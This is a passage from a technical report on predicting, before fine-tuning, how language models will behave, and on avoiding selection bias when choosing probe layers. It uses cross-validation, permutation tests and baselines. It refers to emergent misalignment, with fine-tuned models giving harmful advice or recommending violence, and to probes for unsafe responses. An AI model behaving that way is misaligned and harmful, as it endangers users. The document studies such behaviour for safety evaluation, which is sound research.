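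Luo and colleagues show how TuneAhead's forecasts would work as a filter. If a developer wants at least 55 per cent accuracy and trains only the runs that TuneAhead predicts will reach it, the filter saves 58 per cent of the computation and keeps 94.5 per cent of the successful runs. With a target of 70 per cent, which only 2.9 per cent of runs reach, the filter keeps 84 per cent of the successful runs but selects 8.8 per cent of all runs, so fewer than a third of the selected runs would succeed.

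A held-out run may also use a dataset that appears in the forecaster's training set with other settings. The forecaster has then already been trained on roughly the same outcome, so a stricter test would keep all runs on a dataset on the same side of the split.

Predictions for other models were less accurate. The RMSE was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs on the small Qwen2-0.5B. Luo and colleagues fitted a new predictor for each model, using runs on that model. They describe TuneAhead as a reusable framework but say that a very different model may need its own finished runs.

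### How much of the outcome is fixed in advance

Some uncertainty remains however good the features are. Luo, Wang and Tang's risk decomposition splits the smallest possible expected squared error, after a computing budget *c*, into two parts:

E[Var(R | I_∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I_∞)].

R is the result, I_c is the information available at budget *c*, and I_∞ includes the whole course of training. The first part is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the entire run, and the second is the uncertainty that the rest of the run would resolve. Luo, Wang and Tang call the first part the intrinsic limit and attribute it to noise and to a mismatch between data and model. But if the course of training includes the final weights, a mismatch would already be visible in them, leaving only randomness in testing the model.

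The sum of the two parts at *c* = 0 limits how accurate a forecast made before training can be. If the same configuration gives results with a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds, no method can predict single runs with an RMSE below 2. An average over three seeds has a standard deviation of only 2/√3, or about 1.15. TuneAhead predicts such averages, which is easier than predicting the one run a developer will do.

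Luo, Wang and Tang also argue that the second part shrinks no faster than a power law, K/c^α, once training has settled into a regular phase. If α = 1, doubling the length of the trial run halves the remaining variance, but if α = 0.25, the trial run must be 16 times as long to halve it.

Luo, Wang and Tang compared tasks by training with 1,500 random seeds for each task and each length of trial run. For sentiment classification, the uncertainty fell so quickly that static information was nearly enough. For school maths problems, where training can stall for a long time before it makes progress, a short trial run gave little information. For a third group of tasks, with noisy or ambiguous labels, longer trial runs barely helped. These experiments measure how much results vary between runs, which they warn is not an estimate of the theoretical prediction error, so the paper gives no figure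 comparable to TuneAhead's error of 1.47 points.

Emergent misalignment could belong to any of the three groups.

### Which texts a model will memorise

Memorisation is an unwanted behaviour, and the online demo *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning* forecasts it separately for each training text. The demo covers Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. It has one classifier for each of four public datasets (web pages, books, computer code and mathematical web text), and the classifiers use only features of the model before fine-tuning. Users can compare a text's risk score with what the fine-tuned model wrote, or paste in their own passage.

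The classifiers learned from one fine-tuning run, and the demo tests them on held-out texts from a new run. This is a strength of the design, because a classifier that had learned only details specific to the first run, such as the order of its texts, would fail the test. That order may matter, since *Position* cites evidence from pretraining that models memorise more readily at some stages than at others and gradually forget earlier texts. No feature of the starting model can account for the order, because it isn't known before training.

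But the fresh run uses the same model and dataset. A developer with new data would have to use a classifier fitted to one of the four datasets or complete a training run to fit a new one. The demo also gives no accuracy figure, baseline or list of features, so it shows that such a classifier exists but not how good it is.

The nearest published figures come from Borkar and colleagues' study of distillation, which used a different classifier. For Pythia trained on Wikipedia text, that classifier had an accuracy of 98 per cent and an AUROC of 0.996. It found 97 per cent of the memorised texts, and 95 per cent of the texts it flagged were memorised. Its four features were how well a standard compression program shrinks the text, the teacher model's perplexity, a baseline model's perplexity, and the difference between those two models' predictions. Someone who is not distilling a model has no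 teacher, so they could not compute the teacher's perplexity or the difference in predictions.

Those figures imply that about a quarter of the texts in the test were memorised, the only proportion consistent with all three percentages. Real training sets contain far fewer. At the same error rates, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every correct flag on a dataset where 0.17 per cent of texts are memorised, as in Borkar and colleagues' main experiment. It could still help an engineer who only wants a short list of texts to review, but removing everything it flags would mostly remove harmless text.

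Compressibility contributed most to the predictions. In the version trained on web pages, its standardised weight was −4.50, compared with −1.06 for the next largest. Compressing a text requires no language model, so compressibility is the baseline that a classifier built on Pythia's internal features would have to beat.

Other forecasts of memorisation require some training first. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* extrapolates from trial runs that use less compute. Dentan and colleagues train for 0.2 to 0.4 of an epoch, and their full procedure takes about as much compute as two-thirds of an epoch. Their direct measurement of memorisation requires training 100 extra models for comparison, so the forecast uses about 1/150 of the compute.

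### Counting runs and separating outcomes

The table compares how many independent cases each study has and what it forecasts.

| Study | What varies | Independent cases | Inputs from before training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Starting model | 25 models, from 5 originals | All | Task accuracy |
| Zeng and colleagues | Starting model | 50 versions of one model | All | Task accuracy |
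| STS | Subject tested | 5 pairs of model and dataset | All | Size of change in accuracy |
| TuneAhead | Dataset and settings | Over 1,300 runs | 14 of 24 features | Task accuracy |
| Luo, Wang and Tang | Random seed | 1,500 runs per task and trial length | Not a forecast | Spread of task results |
| Memorisation demo | Training text | One run to fit, a fresh run to check | All | Memorisation |

The studies with the most runs all predict task performance. STS comes somewhat closer to predicting unwanted behaviour, because a drop in engineering accuracy after maths training is a side effect, but such a drop is a loss of ability rather than misalignment.

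A method that predicts accuracy well may not predict harmful behaviour. TuneAhead's forecasts depend heavily on signs of problems in the data or the training, such as duplicates, odd examples and an unstable loss. A dataset of risky financial advice may show none of these signs, because it can be fluent and varied, and a model may learn from it smoothly. TuneAhead could correctly forecast a good exam score for a model that then recommends violence. Luo and colleagues say that TuneAhead should not serve as a safety filter.

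TuneAhead's runs could still help test activation-based forecasts. All the trained models have already been scored a second time, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are factually consistent. TuneAhead predicted those scores with an RMSE of 2.17 points. Scoring the same models for harmlessness would need no new training. One could then add each dataset's mean activation in the starting model to the 14 static features and see whether the error falls. However, most of these datasets are ordinary instruction data, so harmlessness might vary too little to give a clear answer.

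## Choosing layer, summary and penalty without overfitting

Zhang and colleagues fitted all their read-outs at layer 64, although the link between a prompt's starting activation and its later shift was much stronger at layer 32. An obvious next step is to try every layer with both summaries and keep the best read-out, which takes little compute because one forward pass per prompt produces the activations of all the layers. But the best read-out's score will be too high because it is partly due to luck, and with few prompts the whole score can be due to luck.

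### The best of 128 useless candidates

With 64 layers and two summaries (last token and mean), there are 128 candidates. Suppose none of them contains any information about the behaviour scores. Across *n* prompts, the correlation between a candidate's forecasts and the scores then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.056 for 320 prompts and 0.21 for 24. The highest of 128 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.59 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate's expected correlation is about

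2.59/√(n − 1).

This gives 0.145 for 320 prompts and 0.54 for 24. The 0.54 is slightly too high because the normal approximation does not account for the limit of 1 on a correlation. A more exact calculation gives 0.51.

A correlation of 0.145 explains about 2 per cent of the variance, which is negligible compared with the 22 to 52 per cent that the lasso read-outs explained, but a correlation of 0.51 explains 26 per cent. Someone who searched all 128 candidates on the 24 original emergent misalignment questions could therefore expect to find a read-out that looks about as good as the weaker real ones, even if the activations contained nothing useful.

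Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their read-outs make similar forecasts, and a chance pattern in the scores that favours layer 40 probably favours layer 41 too. Suppose the luck of any two candidates has a correlation of ρ. Part of the luck then raises or lowers all the candidates together and doesn't affect which one wins. Only the rest contributes to the winner's advantage, which is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the candidates were independent.

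| Correlation between candidates | Expected best, 320 prompts | Expected best, 24 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

In a real network, ρ is high for neighbouring layers and lower for distant ones, so no single row applies.

Selection also inflates the measured correlation when the candidates contain information. If 128 independent candidates each had a true correlation of 0.6 with the scores of 320 prompts, the highest measured correlation would be about 0.69 on average. If the candidates were instead correlated with each other at ρ = 0.9, it would be about 0.63.

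Reducing the number of candidates helps only modestly. Testing every eighth layer cuts the candidates from 128 to 16, but for independent candidates it lowers the expected best correlation only from 0.145 to 0.10. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals, notes that selection bias can be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. Comparing two summaries at one fixed layer would probably meet that condition.

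### How large the bias was in experiments

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on simulated gene data. Each dataset had two classes of 20 samples and 6,000 random features with the same distribution in both classes, so any classifier will be wrong half the time on new samples.

One of Varma and Simon's classifiers, shrunken centroids, is close to the difference of means. It moves both class averages towards the overall average by an amount Δ, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. They tried a range of values for Δ and recorded the lowest error in 10-fold cross-validation. This error averaged 37.8 per cent, although the true error was 50 per cent. In 18.5 per cent of the datasets it was below 30 per cent, which a researcher would probably have taken for a real finding. When they tuned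 the two settings of a support vector machine instead, the recorded error averaged 41.7 per cent.

They explain the bias with a simple argument. Suppose *K* settings have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the estimates are independent, the lowest one is below the true error with probability

1 − (1/2)^K,

which is 75 per cent for two settings and 99.9 per cent for ten.

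Forty samples with 6,000 features is an extreme case. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 standard datasets with 2 to 60 features each. They tuned two settings of kernel ridge regression, a non-linear relative of ridge regression, either once on all the data before running 10-fold cross-validation or afresh inside every fold. Tuning on all the data gave a lower cross-validation error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On a breast cancer dataset, for example, the error was 26.3 per cent instead of 27.5.

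Differences of about one point are small, but Cawley and Talbot point out that they are often as large as those between competing methods. Someone comparing two summaries could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Searching too widely can also make the chosen read-out worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of their classifier, one with a single scale setting for all features and one with a separate scale for each feature. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the second version had the better cross-validation score during tuning, but its test error was 22.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for the simpler version, because its extra settings had fitted random variation in the training sample. The simpler version had significantly lower test error on most of the 13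 datasets they tested.

When only the layer is being chosen, the bias can be very small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at 12 evenly spaced layers of each model. It compared the accuracy at the best layer with the accuracy when each test fold's layer was chosen using the other two folds. The average difference per task ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. If those accuracies came from ordinary three-fold fits, the probes used to choose the layer had been trained on the test fold, so the comparison might slightly understate the bias. Full nested cross-validation avoids this overlap.

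### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation keeps every choice away from the prompts that supply the final score. With 320 prompts and five folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds of 64.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 256 prompts into five inner folds.
3. For every combination of layer, summary and penalty, fit a read-out on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each inner fold is held out once, and average the scores.
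4. Choose the combination with the best average and refit its read-out on all 256 prompts.
5. Use this read-out to predict the 64 prompts in the outer fold, and record the score and the chosen combination.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.

Any standardisation has to be done within each fit, using only that fit's training data. With 128 pairs of layer and summary and eight penalties, there are 1,024 combinations, so the procedure takes 5 × (1,024 × 5 + 1) = 25,605 fits. This is usually feasible for a linear read-out on a few hundred prompts, and the language model doesn't have to run again.

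Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on their simulated data, leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop. For shrunken centroids on data with no real difference between the classes, the average error estimate rose from 37.8 to 54.2 per cent, much closer to the true error of 50 per cent. In another simulation, ten of the 6,000 features did differ between the classes. The nested estimate for a tuned support vector machine was then 35.3 per cent, and the true error was 32.0 per cent.

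They attribute the remaining pessimism to fitting each classifier on 39 samples instead of 40. That could explain part of the gap between 35.3 and 32.0 per cent, but not the 54.2 per cent error on random data, where the true error is 50 per cent whatever the sample size. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class. Larger outer folds that keep the classes in proportion would avoid this.

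Nested cross-validation is older than these papers. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, it is the method that the statistician Stone called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". Cawley and Talbot also credit a 1974 paper by Stone. *Cross-validation pitfalls* describes Varma and Simon's work as important because it showed how large the bias can be in practice.

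The average depends somewhat on which prompts fall into which folds. For small datasets with many features, *Estimating misclassification error* recommends repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times with different divisions. Repetition reduces this variation, but it reuses the same prompts, so it can't replace a larger sample.

### What the nested score describes

The five outer folds test five read-outs, possibly from five different layers, so their average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search. To get one read-out for future use, a researcher runs the search again on all 320 prompts and refits the chosen combination. This leaves no prompts for testing the final read-out, so the average from the outer folds serves as the estimate of its accuracy.

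*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* also distinguishes an algorithm for building models from a specific model. It adds that the estimate holds only if new cases have the same relationship between features and outcome as the old ones. For prompt-level forecasts, this means the new prompts must be similar to the old ones and the fine-tuned model must be the same.

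Suppose the outer folds choose layers 30, 32, 31, 33 and 52. The nested score is still valid, but it does not measure how well any single layer performs. A researcher should report the layer, summary and penalty chosen in each fold alongside the five outer scores, and plot the average inner score at every layer. If the inner scores are nearly flat from layer 25 to layer 55, the disagreement is harmless, because many layers work about equally well. If each fold has a sharp peak at a different layer, the search is probably fitting noise. Neither pattern supports a claim that one particular layer contains the relevant information.

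Fixing the median or most common choice and then rerunning ordinary cross-validation can make the estimated error too low. Cawley and Talbot tested a similar shortcut, then common in machine learning, on 13 datasets. Each dataset came with 100 random divisions into training and test data, or 20 for the two larger ones. The shortcut was to tune the settings on the first five divisions, take the median of each setting, and use those medians to estimate the error on every division, including the first five. Compared with tuning separately on every division, this lowered the estimated error of kernel ridge regression on 11 of the 13 datasets. On the heart disease data, it fell from 16.7 to 15.7 per cent.

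Some of the training data in the first five divisions appears as test data in others, which explains part of the bias. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data, with new samples for every training and test set, and the median settings still did better. The median of five searches is more reliable than the result of one, so its score overstates the performance a researcher can expect from a single search on a single training set.

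When they tuned all three classifiers separately on every division, the classifiers performed about equally well. When they gave only kernel ridge regression the median settings, it falsely appeared significantly better than the other two.

### Fixing the layer in advance

Choosing the layer before seeing any scores avoids selection bias from searching over layers. Zhang and colleagues used only layer 64 and reported both summaries, so the 128-candidate problem does not affect their results. The penalty is the only setting they may have tuned.

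However, the fixed layer may be a poor one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) fitted probes for biased text at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, two small, old language models. In one kind of test, the choice of layer hardly mattered because every layer had an AUROC close to 1. In a harder kind, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's. Part of that gain may be luck, since the best of many layers can beat one fixed layer by chance.

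The paper recommends avoiding the last layer and scanning the others for each model. It found no good default layer because the best depth varied with the model and the type of bias. The best layer was 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, which the paper attributes to the signal's dependence on particular words. A forecast of behaviour after fine-tuning may depend less on individual words, so its best layers could well be deeper.

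A researcher can also choose the layer on separate data. Since all their models have 64 layers, Zhang and colleagues could search every layer on the general questions, pick the best one, and test it on the harmfulness questions. The result would be free of selection bias, but the predictions would be less accurate if the best layer differed between questions or models.

### One validation set and one final test

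A researcher can instead split the prompts once into training, validation and test sets, then fit the read-outs on the training set, choose among them on the validation set, and score only the chosen one on the test set. This needs far fewer fits than nested cross-validation, but it tests the read-out on far fewer prompts.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used such a split when predicting whether a model will solve a problem. They searched every layer, every token position in the last part of the chat template, and eight penalties. For a 28-layer model with five such positions, that is 1,120 combinations. According to their appendix, they held out 20 per cent of the training data for validation and used the test set only once, but the main text mentions five-fold cross-validation. Either way, the test scores are free of selection bias as long as the test set played no part in the search.

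The winner's test score was lower than its validation score in 15 of the 19 pairs of model and dataset with published scores, equal in one and higher in three. These counts treat one model at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. The table gives the averages for each dataset.

| Dataset | Validation problems | Test problems | Average validation score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
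| MATH | 1,500 | 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| AMC | 160 | 2,975 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | 1,195 | 1,319 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| AIME | 149 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The pattern mostly fits selection bias, which should be small on MATH, with its 1,500 validation problems, and larger on AMC and AIME. GSM8K is an exception because of one result, a fall from 0.921 to 0.629 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. The other four GSM8K results fall by 0.01 on average. With 1,195 validation problems, selection bias alone cannot explain a fall of 0.29, so the validation and test data may differ in some other way.

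AIME shows the weakness of a small final test. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, the AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.286, which is much worse than guessing. But the model solves about 96 per cent of AIME problems, so a test set of 30 probably contains only one or two failures. Two failures and 28 successes form 56 pairs, and ranking 16 of them correctly gives an AUROC of 0.286. The score is unbiased, but it may depend on how the probe ranked just two problems. Nested cross-validation would have tested the procedure on all 777 AIME problems.

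The chosen layers also varied more on AIME, the smaller dataset. For gpt-oss-20b at high, medium and low effort, the search chose layers 15, 15 and 17 on MATH, and layers 10, 19 and 24 on AIME. The best layer could depend on the level of effort, but one would also expect this kind of scatter from a validation set with few failures.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, had a similar problem during validation. It fitted a probe at every layer and chose the layer with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on unsafe and other responses. One Qwen model produced only two unsafe responses in the validation set, both from the same family of scenarios. If the two count equally, classifying one of them differently changes a layer's balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. *PRISM* warns that its validation scores don't account for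 choosing the best of many layers, and it did not use the final test data to choose the layer.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses among 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training set, so it doesn't have to give up part of that set for validation. It then reports results on separate evaluation sets. To save compute, it fits a difference-of-means probe at each layer during the search, and tests other kinds of probe only at the chosen layer. Those probes might have done better at a different layer, but the choice cannot bias the evaluation scores because it doesn't use the evaluation sets.

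Any single split can also favour one method by chance. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on 100 splits of the same dataset, and the one with the better average won on 64 and lost on 36.

### Averaging over layers

A researcher can avoid choosing a layer by fitting a read-out at each one and averaging the forecasts. Cawley and Talbot list averaging as one remedy for overfitting in selection. If the layers make partly independent errors, the average can be more accurate than the best single layer. But poor layers add noise, which the good layers may not outweigh.

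Averaging the layers' accuracy scores, by contrast, describes a typical layer and doesn't produce a combined forecast. *The Reference Matters* (2026) does something similar when comparing two ways of predicting properties of a network from the weights of one layer. It reports figures that don't depend on finding the best layer: the share of layers at which one method beats the other, along with each method's median and minimum accuracy across the middle 70 per cent of layers.

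Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, combined averaging with a rule for rejecting weak layers. They studied how to change a model's beliefs by training its pretrained version and adding the resulting weight changes to the post-trained version. To measure those beliefs, they fitted logistic regressions to the original model's activations on 1,600 true and false statements, 400 from each of four datasets on translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts.

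Nutter and colleagues considered only layers at least 40 per cent of the way through the network, and kept a layer if its probe had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the statements it had trained on. With thousands of features and 1,600 statements, a probe can reach that level even if it has learned nothing general about truth. The AUROC threshold seems to have rejected no layers. Qwen3-14B has 41 sets of activations, numbered 0 to 40, including the one before the first layer. Sets 16 to 40 are at least 40 per cent deep, which gives 25, the same number that Nutter and colleagues kept. The same calculation gives the published number for each of their other three models.

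They then checked the kept layers properly, by fitting each probe on three of the datasets and testing it on the fourth.

| Model | Layers kept | AUROC on training data | AUROC on left-out datasets | Lowest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.846 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 39 | 0.981 | 0.899 | 0.671 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.817 |

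The averages show that the probes generally work on unfamiliar kinds of statement. But the training score did not predict the result of 0.615 for Qwen3-14B, which is not far above guessing. Nutter and colleagues averaged over all the kept layers instead of picking the best, so their rule causes little selection bias, but it let in layers that transfer badly. They could have rejected those layers by applying the same threshold to the scores on left-out datasets, but would then have needed a fifth dataset to test the layers that remained.

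### The simplest choice within one standard error

When several candidates have nearly the same inner score, the highest one may rank first by chance. Under the one-standard-error rule, the researcher finds the best average score, subtracts its standard error, and takes the simplest candidate that scores at least the result.

Suppose the best candidate has an average R² of 0.45 over five inner folds, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across folds. The usual standard error is 0.10/√5, or 0.045, so any candidate with an R² of at least 0.405 qualifies. This treats the five fold scores as independent, which they are not. With the Nadeau–Bengio correction, the standard error is

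0.10 × √(1/5 + 1/4) = 0.067,

and the threshold falls to 0.383.

"Simplest" has a clear meaning for the penalty, because a stronger penalty gives a simpler read-out. Layers and summaries have no such natural order, so the researcher has to set one before looking at the scores, for instance by preferring the last token to the mean, and then the layer closest to the middle of the network. A researcher who sets the order after seeing the scores could choose one that favours a particular layer or summary.

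*Probing and Steering* chooses the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC and prefers the earliest only when layers tie exactly. It would therefore choose a later layer even if its AUROC were only 0.001 higher.

The rule usually lowers accuracy slightly and makes the choice more stable. It doesn't remove selection bias, since the researcher still uses the inner scores to choose. The final score has to come from outer folds or a separate test set, and the researcher has to apply the rule inside each inner search.

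### Permutation tests that repeat the search

A permutation test on the winning read-out alone gives a p-value that is too low, because the shuffled analyses get one attempt each while the real analysis had 128. The shuffled analyses need the same number of attempts:

1. Run the full search on the real scores and record the best result, T.
2. Shuffle the scores among the prompts once, and use this same shuffled list for every layer, summary and penalty.
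3. Run the full search again and record its best result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *m* times, and count how often the shuffled result is at least as good as T. Call this count *b*.

The p-value is then (1 + b)/(1 + m), as before.

Suppose the best of the 128 candidates has a correlation of 0.16 with the scores of 320 prompts. If that candidate had been chosen in advance, the probability of a correlation that high by chance would be about 0.002. For the best of 128 independent candidates, the probability is 0.23.

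The search-wide test also adjusts for the similarity between layers. It uses the same shuffled list for all candidates, which keeps the relationships between their activations intact, so the chance scores of neighbouring layers rise and fall together, as they do in the real analysis. If the best candidate had a p-value of 0.002 on its own and the 128 candidates behaved like 10 independent ones, the test would give a p-value of about 0.02. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, would give 0.26 however similar the candidates were, and would miss a probably real effect.

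*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used activations at the last prompt token from every fourth layer to predict which prompts would lead to one particular kind of response. With only 100 prompts and 8,192 features, the risk of overfitting was high. The paper chose the penalty by nested cross-validation and reran the entire procedure on 200 shuffles at each layer. This gives a valid p-value for each layer separately, but not for the best layer unless each shuffle also repeats the choice of layer. If no layer contained any information and the tests were independent, the lowest of 20 p-values would fall below 0.05 in 64 per cent of cases.

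The best results from the shuffled searches show how much a search can gain from luck when there is nothing to find. Accuracy should be estimated with nested cross-validation rather than by subtracting the average of these results from the real one, because the gain from luck is different when some candidates are really better than others. The permutation test can repeat the whole nested procedure. With 200 shuffles and the real analysis, this takes 201 × 25,605, or about 5.1 million fits. For ridge regression, most of these are only matrix multiplications, but for lasso a researcher might need to use fewer layers or penalties.

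### Comparing two summaries on the same folds

The inner search in nested cross-validation can choose the summary along with the layer and penalty. To compare the last token with the mean, however, a researcher needs a nested score for each. This requires running the procedure twice on the same outer folds, with the inner search choosing the layer and penalty separately for each summary.

The comparison should then use the difference within each fold. Suppose the two summaries get these R² values:

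| Outer fold | Last token | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Each summary's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.07 across folds, which makes an average difference of 0.04 look like noise. But both summaries do badly on fold 3 and well on fold 2, and the last token is ahead in every fold. The differences have a standard deviation of only 0.01. With the Nadeau–Bengio correction, the test statistic is

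t = 0.04/(0.01 × √(1/5 + 1/4)) = 6.0.

With five folds, a value above 2.78 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the last token's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in how the prompts were split into folds.

Both summaries need an equal chance to benefit from the search. Trying every position in the chat template can easily produce five versions of the last-token summary, while there is only one mean over the prompt. If the researcher reports the best score for each summary, the last-token summary has five times as many chances to score well by luck.

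Cawley and Talbot found that a biased evaluation can help one method more than another. With the median settings for both kernel ridge regression and a Gaussian process classifier, the bias differed significantly between the two on five of the 13 datasets, and each time it favoured kernel ridge regression. They then deliberately made the tuning less reliable. Proper evaluation showed that this worsened performance, but evaluation with the median settings did not. A biased comparison of two summaries could therefore favour the one whose layer is harder to choose reliably.

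## Baselines, leakage and transfer to new training runs

Nested cross-validation corrects for the chance that a search over many options finds a good score by luck. The corrected score can still be misleading if word counts predict the fine-tuned model's behaviour equally well, if the held-out prompts are rewordings of the training prompts, or if the read-out works for only one training run.

### Forecasts that use no activations

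A read-out that detects only dangerous subjects could have a good held-out R² and a low permutation p-value. To find out what the activations add, a researcher has to fit activation-free predictors to the same scores, using the same folds.

A common baseline is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that appear in few other texts. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted separate regressions on TF-IDF features and on each problem's word count, choosing the penalties on validation data as they did for their probes. The table gives the rank correlations between the predictions and how often each model solved problems from AMC, a school maths competition.

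| Model | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probe does best in every row, but word counts alone reach 62 to 73 per cent of its correlation. On some other tasks, simple predictors do better than the probe. For a distilled DeepSeek model on coding problems, TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.83 and the probe 0.81. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths with a single answer per problem, length had 0.73 and the probe 0.68, although that average includes a test set of only 30 problems. These probes predict the success of the same model whose activations they read, so the gap may differ in size when the activations are used to predict behaviour after fine-tuning.

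Prompt length is an especially important baseline for squared projections of the mean activation. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation between them, so the mean vectors of longer prompts tend to have smaller norms. A read-out could therefore predict harm from prompt length.

Text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning, are a stronger baseline than word counts. If embeddings predict the scores as well as the starting model's activations do, the forecast probably depends on the question's meaning and not on anything particular to the starting model.

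The starting model's behaviour score is another obvious baseline, but it may vary too little to be useful. In the one run for which Zhang and colleagues publish every question's score, most of the instruct model's scores before training are almost exactly 100, and their correlation with the scores afterwards is about 0.25. Without one version of the question about making a quick buck, the correlation is about zero. The probability that the starting model gives to a fixed harmful answer would vary more, and it also comes from the model's outputs.

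### Forecasts from examples in the prompt

A forecaster can also place training examples in the starting model's prompt, add a test question and have a judge score the answers. This method needs no finished fine-tuning run and, unlike a read-out on prompt activations, gives different forecasts for different datasets.

Forecasting from in-context examples can fail badly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which examples in the prompt caused misalignment at rates of 2 to 17 per cent for medical and security data, but never for insecure code. Such a forecast would therefore have missed the original case of emergent misalignment, which involved insecure code. As a baseline, it is easy to beat for insecure code but harder to beat for bad medical advice.

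In-context scores can still be useful when they underestimate the harm. If they do so consistently, a forecaster can correct them with a regression fitted to earlier datasets. They may also rank the questions correctly, but checking this takes many samples, because at a rate of 5 per cent, 50 answers contain only two or three harmful ones on average.

### Making the baseline strong enough

To test whether a model was trained on certain texts, Braun uses a set of controls that includes the mean activation before the first layer, the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences, simple features such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text. A classifier using only these controls had an accuracy of 0.855 to 0.856 on WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia texts from before and after a model's training cut-off. Its accuracy was at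 chance, 0.490 to 0.521, on texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. A probe accuracy of 0.85 on the Pile texts would therefore be strong evidence that the probe detects training exposure, but the same accuracy on WikiMIA would be no evidence, because the controls alone achieve it.

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's may seem to solve the problem, but Braun found that the result depends on how many features the baseline has. In simulations, the activations had 96 dimensions and contained nothing beyond surface differences between the texts. Testing the largest difference over layers gave these results:

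| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 98.8% |

Adding features to the baseline without adding texts makes its weight estimates less accurate. This lowers the baseline's accuracy, which makes the activations appear to add predictive information.

A TF-IDF baseline for 320 questions could easily have this problem, since the questions may contain more than a thousand different words. A researcher can reduce the word counts and the activations to the same number of features, tune a separate penalty for each, and compare the activations with the best of several baselines. Fitting a read-out to the baseline features and activations together also helps. If its held-out R² is no higher than the baseline's alone, the activations probably add little.

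The baseline's score is also an estimate. In tests on deliberately contaminated models, Braun subtracted a baseline estimated from a random split of reference texts. Repeating the split showed that this baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation results used to judge significance. Allowing for that variation raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Comparing an R² of 0.45 for activations with 0.40 for TF-IDF therefore requires a test of the difference, because separate p-values against chance do not test it.

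### Paraphrases in different folds

Ordinary cross-validation assigns prompts to folds at random. If the collection contains "How can I make money fast?" and "What's the quickest way to earn some cash?", one may be in the training folds and the other in the test fold. Their activations and scores are likely to be similar, so a read-out can do well on the test question by memorising the training one.

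Suppose a collection has many topics, each with several paraphrases. The scores have a variance of 400 between topics and 100 between paraphrases of the same topic. A read-out recognises each topic but has learned nothing that applies to a new one. If three paraphrases of a test question are in the training folds, predicting their average score gives an expected squared error of

100 + 100/3 = 133,

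so R² is 1 − 133/500, or 0.73. If all paraphrases of a topic are in the same fold, R² is about zero.

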